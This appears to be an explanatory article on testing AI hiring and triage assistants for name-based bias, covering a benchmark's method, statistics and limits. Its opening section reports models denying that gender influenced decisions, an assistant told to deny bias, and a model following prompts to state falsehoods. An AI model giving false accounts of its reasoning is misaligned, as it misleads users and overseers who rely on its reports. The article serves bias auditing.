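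Direct tests support this doubt. When swapping the genders changed a model's decision in Liu and colleagues' tests, the model often denied that gender had influenced it. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the reasons the models gave never mentioned gender.

A model can read its system prompt, but its account of the context may still be unreliable because the prompt may include instructions to conceal information. Hossain and colleagues instructed the biased assistant in their experiment to deny being biased. OpenAI's message about custom instructions isn't meant to hide bias, but it tells the model not to mention the profile or the instructions themselves unless the request is directly related. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 judges the harm to be low, it follows system prompts that ask it to state something false more often than other recent Claude models do.

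Training can also shape these accounts. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its own circumstances, the model's answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training. Training could have produced that caveat too, so it doesn't make the other answers more reliable.

A tester can check the assistant's explanations of its bias by asking about a bias that doesn't exist. If the test found that the assistant favoured women, the tester can ask in a new conversation why it favoured men. An equally confident answer would show that the explanations don't depend on what the assistant did. The explanations can still suggest something to test. If the assistant attributes the gap to a sentence about "assertive" candidates, the company can look for that sentence in its own prompt, delete it and measure the gap again. A user can't do this with a hidden prompt,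 and can't be sure that the sentence exists.

### Testing decisions instead of answers

A hiring assistant may also reject an applicant or ask for more documents without anyone reading its explanation. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are systems that take actions, in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each invented profile appears in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model returns a decision and a score.

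The researchers ran the profiles under five conditions, in which the model decided directly, decided after a longer instruction that added nothing, reasoned step by step, simulated a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or could ask for one more piece of information. Each decision came from a single request and no tools ran, so the benchmark tests decisions more than it tests agents at work. In June and August 2026, the researchers collected 7,909 decisions from Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Llama 3.1 8B.

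The highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, further apart than two random numbers. For normally distributed noise, the average distances are 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if names had no effect. An earlier draft compared the range of the six scores with a noise floor based on two repeated calls, and the researchers took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for bias. When the noise floor also used six values, the number of results above it fell from 32 of 40 to 10.

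The main test shuffles the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and recalculates each group's average score. If names don't matter, the real averages should be no further apart than the shuffled ones. Of 34 tests, 4 were significant after correction, all in hiring. The differences were significant for Sonnet and Llama when they decided directly, and for Sonnet and Fable with the simulated debate. White men's names had the lowest average in all four, between 1.44 and 2.67 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50 percent of the White men and 64.6 percent of the Black women.

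These are differences between combinations of race and gender, and the study doesn't report a separate gender gap. If White men scored 2 points lower than the other five groups, and those five scored the same, the average for men would be only 0.67 points below the average for women. The researchers also used just five names per group, so a few unusual names could explain part of the pattern. They say this direction is the finding they would most expect a replication to overturn.

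To put the effect in proportion, the researchers divided the variation in scores into components:

score = overall average + profile + group + noise

The profile accounted for at least 77 percent of the variance and the group for at most 0.74 percent. These shares depend on the choice of cases, and the researchers had deliberately included both strong and weak applicants. They prefer to compare the group effect with the noise between repeated calls. In the four significant results, the standard deviation of the group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise. If only one of the six groups had shifted, its shift would have been about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations of the noise.

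The test could miss effects in that range. With 24 hiring profiles and two calls for each version, it had a 98 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 in one group but only a 66 percent chance for a shift of 0.5. With 12 profiles and three calls, as in most of Haiku's lending and triage tests, the chances were 92 and 48 percent. The lack of significant results in those tests is therefore evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers recommend 36 profiles and three calls, which would detect a shift of 0.5 about 97 percent of the time.

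The study also had a problem with hidden context. The software that sent requests to the Claude models added its own framing and chose the temperature. In August, it recorded only "Haiku" or "Sonnet" instead of an exact version. If Haiku's version changed between June and August, the study would have counted the difference between the versions as noise.

Text that is identical for every applicant can still change the gap between groups, because it can change how much an applicant's name affects the model's decision. Meta's culture page widened the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, although it was identical for every candidate. Morla and colleagues argue that the framing can't create a difference between groups because it was identical for all six versions of each profile, but that doesn't rule out an effect. Llama offers a partial check because they ran it on their own machine. White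 men's names came last there too when it decided directly, so that ordering can occur without Anthropic's hidden set-up, though the set-up may still affect the size of the gap in the Claude models.

An agent that takes several steps would be harder to test. Once it runs a different search about Keisha than about DeShawn, it reads different results, and the two runs no longer share a context. A tester can feed both runs the same recorded results, which shows how the agent reacts to the name at each step. The tester can also let both runs continue freely, which shows how far small differences accumulate but makes it harder to tell which step produced them.
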